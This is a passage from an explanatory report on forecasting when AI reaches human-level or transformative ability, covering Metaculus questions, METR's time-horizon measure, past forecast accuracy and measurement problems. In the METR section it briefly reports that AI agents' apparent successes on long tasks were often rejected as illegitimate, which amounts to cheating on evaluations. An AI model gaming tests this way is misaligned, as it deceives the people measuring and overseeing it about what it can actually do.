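The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that gap is 17 years of progress. If it grows threefold a year, the gap is about 36 years. Nobody has a good way to tell which comparison is right, since training a network is not much like either growing up or evolving. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount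 one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Companies have since used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a single model without producing what Cotra was forecasting, so the lowest estimate, to which she had given little weight, was too low.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier, to about 2040. She said this was partly because progress had been faster than she expected, and partly because she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar, with more emphasis on AI that could automate AI research.

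### Always twenty years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third said it was 15 to 25 years away. Simon's 1960 forecast of less than 25 years was an early example. Jansen similarly observed that AI's promoters rarely give a definite delivery date but almost always say it is near.

One explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to interest a sponsor and too far away for anyone to check soon. But the predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, and they may differ from those who thought the question was impossible to answer. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were much like other people's. In 2016 Katja Grace traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed with her, so it's no longer evidence that expertise is useless.

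Forecasters have a long record of predicting human-level AI too early, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions but doesn't show that the latest ones are also too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. However, Todd was judging near-term forecasts, and their accuracy is little evidence of when AI will match the last human ability.

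### Writing a definition that someone can check

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, needs questions that a moderator can eventually settle. In January 2020 a user called Anthony wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. One system has to do four things:

- pass a fairly easy version of Turing's test, like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest;
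- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages;
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ethan Mollick repeated a claim that AI had already passed the first three tests, with GPT-4.5 passing the conversation, GPT-3 the pronouns and GPT-4 the SAT. That left only the game, but the question requires a single system to pass every test. It was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027, only a month earlier than the forecast from the previous year. The forecast barely moved while AI improved enormously, perhaps because people were predicting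 when somebody would get around to testing a modern model on an old video game.

Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) sets a higher bar. The system has to get through two hours of questioning by interrogators who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. It also has to answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. It must be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its answers or describe what it is doing as it builds the car.

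Every condition has to hold, so the date depends on whichever is met last, as in the last row of the example with three abilities. That condition may well be the model car. A system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail Barnett's test, even though it would change the economy a great deal. A chatbot could also fail the conversation because of its company's policy rather than a lack of ability, since an interrogator can unmask it by asking for something its makers have trained it to refuse.

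The median forecast for Barnett's question has changed considerably. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives a median of 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. Between those dates, in February 2025, Metaculus showed April 2030. The median was still in 2033 that October, but by the second half of 2026 it had moved back to November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. These changes are easier to interpret than Cotra's because the question's definition is fixed.

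### Forecasting effects instead

Forecasters can also avoid defining intelligence by predicting AI's effects on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI needn't resemble a person or be a single system, since many specialised programs could together transform the economy. Even a very capable general system might not qualify if nobody was allowed to use it.

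"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still vague, because that revolution took generations. A historian could date it from the first factories or from when most people's lives had changed. Cotra's report was more specific, describing a tenfold rise in economic growth, from about 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Statisticians can measure that rise, but only after it has happened, which is too late for a warning. Growth also depends on laws, energy supplies and how fast companies reorganise, so two forecasters could agree completely about AI systems and still give different dates because one expects slower adoption.

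In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 to forecast when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave an even chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Defining "transformative" as 99% of tasks instead of 90% therefore adds 25 years to the median forecast. The measure is still one of capability, because it counts the tasks AI could do rather than those employers would use it for.

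The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI's effects without setting a sharp threshold. Its panel estimates how likely AI is to reach each level of the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. In 2026 the experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9, which includes agriculture, and an 11% chance of being at level 10, which includes the rise of humans. These answers give more information than a single date would, though people may still disagree about whether a future AI matters as much as agriculture did.

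### Is a single date still useful?

People who have to act often need a threshold. A school leaver choosing a career can't make a separate plan for every ability, and whoever writes a safety rule has to specify when it applies. The threshold can be narrower than human-level AI in general. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Outsiders can't easily observe that preference, but the threshold has a clear purpose, since it marks a point at which AI research itself might speed up.

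That possibility is also the best argument that a single date might be nearly right. In the example with three abilities, planning reaches human level after four years, when object handling is at 60 points. Suppose AI systems then do so much of the research that progress triples, to 30 points a year. The remaining 40 points take 1.3 years instead of four, so the last ability arrives after 5.3 years instead of eight. The gap between the first and last abilities shrinks from six years to 3.3. With a larger speed-up, the abilities would arrive so close together that the choice of rule would hardly matter.

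This depends on whether faster research helps the slowest ability. Robots have to practise with real bottles and caps, and adding programmers can't make a physical experiment run much faster. Simulation could remove some of that limit. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a related argument, that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI did nearly all research. The median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question was about a time when machines could already do every task, so the answers don't show how far apart the last few abilities would arrive.

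Even with a good threshold, a median forecast can be a poor basis for planning. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, small uncertainties grow so large that a median may be of little use for decisions. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. A government that prepared only for 2047 would have ignored the 10% chance of needing the same plans twenty years earlier.

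## Can each ability be forecast separately?

Forecasters can avoid arguing about which tasks count towards human-level AI by predicting one ability at a time. Software engineering is the best place to try this, because METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has tracked it across years of model releases with one measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

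### From stopwatch to curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks from software engineering and research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate.
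2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program checks the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate at each task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on. Those two points make β about 0.56. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance at a task that takes a person eight hours, and a 99% chance only at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish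 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a model's horizon alone which two-hour tasks it can do.

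### The latest estimates

In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131, so the estimated speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

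The figure of a week is much less certain than it sounds, because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Even in January's collection, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that earlier in the year METR put the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. At 80% reliability, the figure was only an hour and a half. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had not completed the tasks legitimately.

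The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

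Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, though METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. In its July 2025 comparison, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but about two minutes on tests of operating a computer by sight. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about once every 20 months.

### When will AI do a month of work?

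A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Getting from a one-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes

log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4 doublings

which is about 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 if each takes four. Counting from March 2025, the first rate gives July 2029 and the second gives September 2027.

Both projections have been too slow so far. By September 2026, after 18 months, the horizon would have been about 6 hours at the seven-month doubling rate and about 23 hours at the four-month rate. METR's estimate for Astra, released that month, is about 40 hours, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Reaching 167 hours would take about two more doublings, or until about April 2027 at 3.6 months each.

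A customer who wants 80% reliability has to wait longer than one who accepts 50%. In early 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability were an eighth as long as those it could complete with 50% reliability, a gap of three doublings. If that ratio holds, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks 11 months after it reached 50%, or 21 months after if the doubling time lengthened to seven months again.

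### The record of narrow forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
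| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, where the best score had been 6.9%, and overestimated progress on pictures designed to mislead. No single adjustment to an overall rate of progress could have corrected both errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same caution when it checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants had predicted progress on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long texts, and whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

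The institute's expert panel also seems to have been surprised by a year's progress, since its members expected larger effects from AI when asked in 2026 than when asked in 2025. Nobody can check those estimates until 2040, though.

Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). The November estimate is near the top of her range.

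Some people expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, would be 85% by late summer. A reader pointed out in reply to tdo that the actual best score was about 75%.

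Forecasters have most clearly underestimated progress on mathematics and exam questions. Because the answers are easy to check, companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on huge numbers of these questions. The record may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate progress, though. Researchers like to build benchmarks just beyond the ability of current models, so forecasts tend to cover abilities that were about to improve, and few people made dated predictions about manual tasks such as unscrewing bottle caps.

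### When the test runs out

FrontierMath's hardest tier was supposed to stay difficult for AI models for years. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Forecasters can't learn much more from the test, because even a model twice as good at mathematics could gain only 2.4 points.

Scores near the bottom and top of a benchmark also hide steady progress. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score / (1 − score)), rose by the same amount every month between those two results. The score would have gone like this:

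| Months after July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

Although the ability improved at a constant rate, a straight line through the first three months would give a forecast of about 65% after 14 months, while a line through the next four months would give 100% in less than a year.

METR's tasks face the same problem. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage, but measuring a longer one requires longer tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the leading models could do nearly everything in the collection. Adding harder tasks helps for a while, but a month-long task takes people a month to do, and by then there may be a better model.

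### Is progress linear or exponential?

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly by Elo rating, the usual measure of players' strength. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same progress is exponential if one instead measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. Suppose a program starts level with that opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record would be:

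| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises steadily, the odds grow faster and faster, and the chance of winning levels off. A headline that progress is "exponential" or "slowing down" therefore means little unless the writer names the scale.

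The choice between exponential and linear growth can move a forecast by decades. Suppose a horizon grows from one hour to two in seven months. It would reach 167 hours after 52 months if it kept doubling at that rate, but after 97 years if it kept gaining one hour every seven months. The evidence supports doubling in this case, since METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line.

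Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Part of the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI could complete in earlier years may have come from progress through the range where difficulty hardly rose.

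Ord also compares the horizon to "mean time between failures", an engineering measure that becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, however long they were. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and a better system might do harder work with less computing power.

### Jobs that need several abilities

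Real work usually requires several abilities together. A programmer has to find out what the customer wants, write code that works, document it, and notice when the plan is bad. In a small METR study in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks from real software projects, but none of it was ready to use, because of faults such as missing tests and poor documentation. Even an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have been a poor guide to how much of the code was usable.

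METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The tasks are too few and the grades too rough to estimate a doubling time for judgment. Epoch AI also tested models on its own work and found that none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

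Companies' internal figures give some idea of how large the gap may be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on work that their own staff gave to AI. Naam estimated the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons estimated from the same models' general capability scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer. The two sets of figures involve different tasks and different judges of success, so weak abilities may not account for the whole gap. But a manager who planned around the longer figures would greatly overestimate how long a task AI could handle.

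If a job fails whenever one ability is missing, its date is the date of the last ability. Separate forecasts can make that date look too early. Suppose a job needs five abilities and each has a 50% chance of being good enough by 2030. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Suppose a job needs five abilities, each with a 50% chance of arriving by a given date. The chance of having all five by then is 50% if they always arrive together, and lower if they don't. To forecast the job, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how far the abilities depend on one another, as well as forecast each one. Engineers may also find ways around a weak ability, for example by having a person check the plan before an agent starts work.

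### What a forecast needs from its data

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of this kind up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems, so its percentages don't describe every model. Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, but found both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute for only seven systems. Companies don't disclose the training compute of most leading closed models, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon.

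Changes to the tests were another difficulty. Among seven systems that METR had measured with both its original tasks and the January 2026 collection, each doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this would show a burst of progress caused by the change of tests. The right adjustment can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, differ by a roughly constant amount in log-odds but not in percentage points. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. The METR comparison had seven and the MMLU comparison had six.

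The audit also found that 52 of its 71 main measurements came from METR. They are useful measurements, but if METR's tasks have a flaw, all 52 may share it. Costa asks anyone who publishes a dated forecast to report six things:

- exactly what the forecast is about, and for which systems and tasks;
- the version of the benchmark, and how its scores relate to those of earlier versions;
- the model, tools, computing budget and method of scoring;
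- how many systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome, and why the others don't;
- where the data came from, and whether anyone has replicated them independently;
- a test of the method on past data, with rules fixed in advance.

METR's horizon for software does well on the first three. Its target is clear, and METR publishes its analysis code and measured some models on both versions. The horizon does worse on independent replication, since reanalysing METR's data isn't the same as timing other people on other tasks. Most other abilities fall further short, and judgment hardly has a series. A robot's score depends heavily on its body and controls, so a series that mixes robots can't show how fast the models improved.

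### Separate forecasts or one trend?

Since scores on many tests rise together, a forecaster could extend one general trend instead of forecasting each ability separately. The general trend rests on far more data, and it provides some evidence about abilities that researchers have only just begun to measure. But it would not have shown the difference between mathematics and altered pictures in Steinhardt's forecasts, and the 33- and 41-fold gaps that Naam found came from using general scores to estimate how long a task AI could handle.

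Statisticians often combine the two. Suppose an ability has improved by 12 points a year, but only three measurements support that figure, so its standard error is 4. Similar abilities improve by 6 points a year on average, and their true rates typically differ from that average by 2. The best estimate gives the ability's own record a weight of

*w* = 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2

and the general rate the remaining 0.8, which makes 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 points a year. With enough measurements to bring the standard error down to 1, the ability's own record gets a weight of 0.8, and the estimate rises to 10.8. A new benchmark should therefore borrow heavily from the general trend, while software engineering, with its long series, can mostly stand alone.

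Forecasting one ability from progress in others works only if they improve for similar reasons. Coding and mathematics are a reasonable pair, since models learn both from text and can practise both on problems with checkable answers. There is much less reason to expect a robot's grip to improve at the same pace.

A general trend can also be useful when one ability stays far behind the others, as long as they improve at the same rate. If the horizon for OpenAI's everyday work were 33 times shorter than the one extrapolated from general scores, and both doubled every 3.6 months, everyday work would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months. A forecaster could then add 18 months to the date from the general trend. But Naam reports that the everyday-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company are too few to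 show whether this will continue. If it does, the delay will keep growing, and estimating it will require a separate forecast of everyday work.
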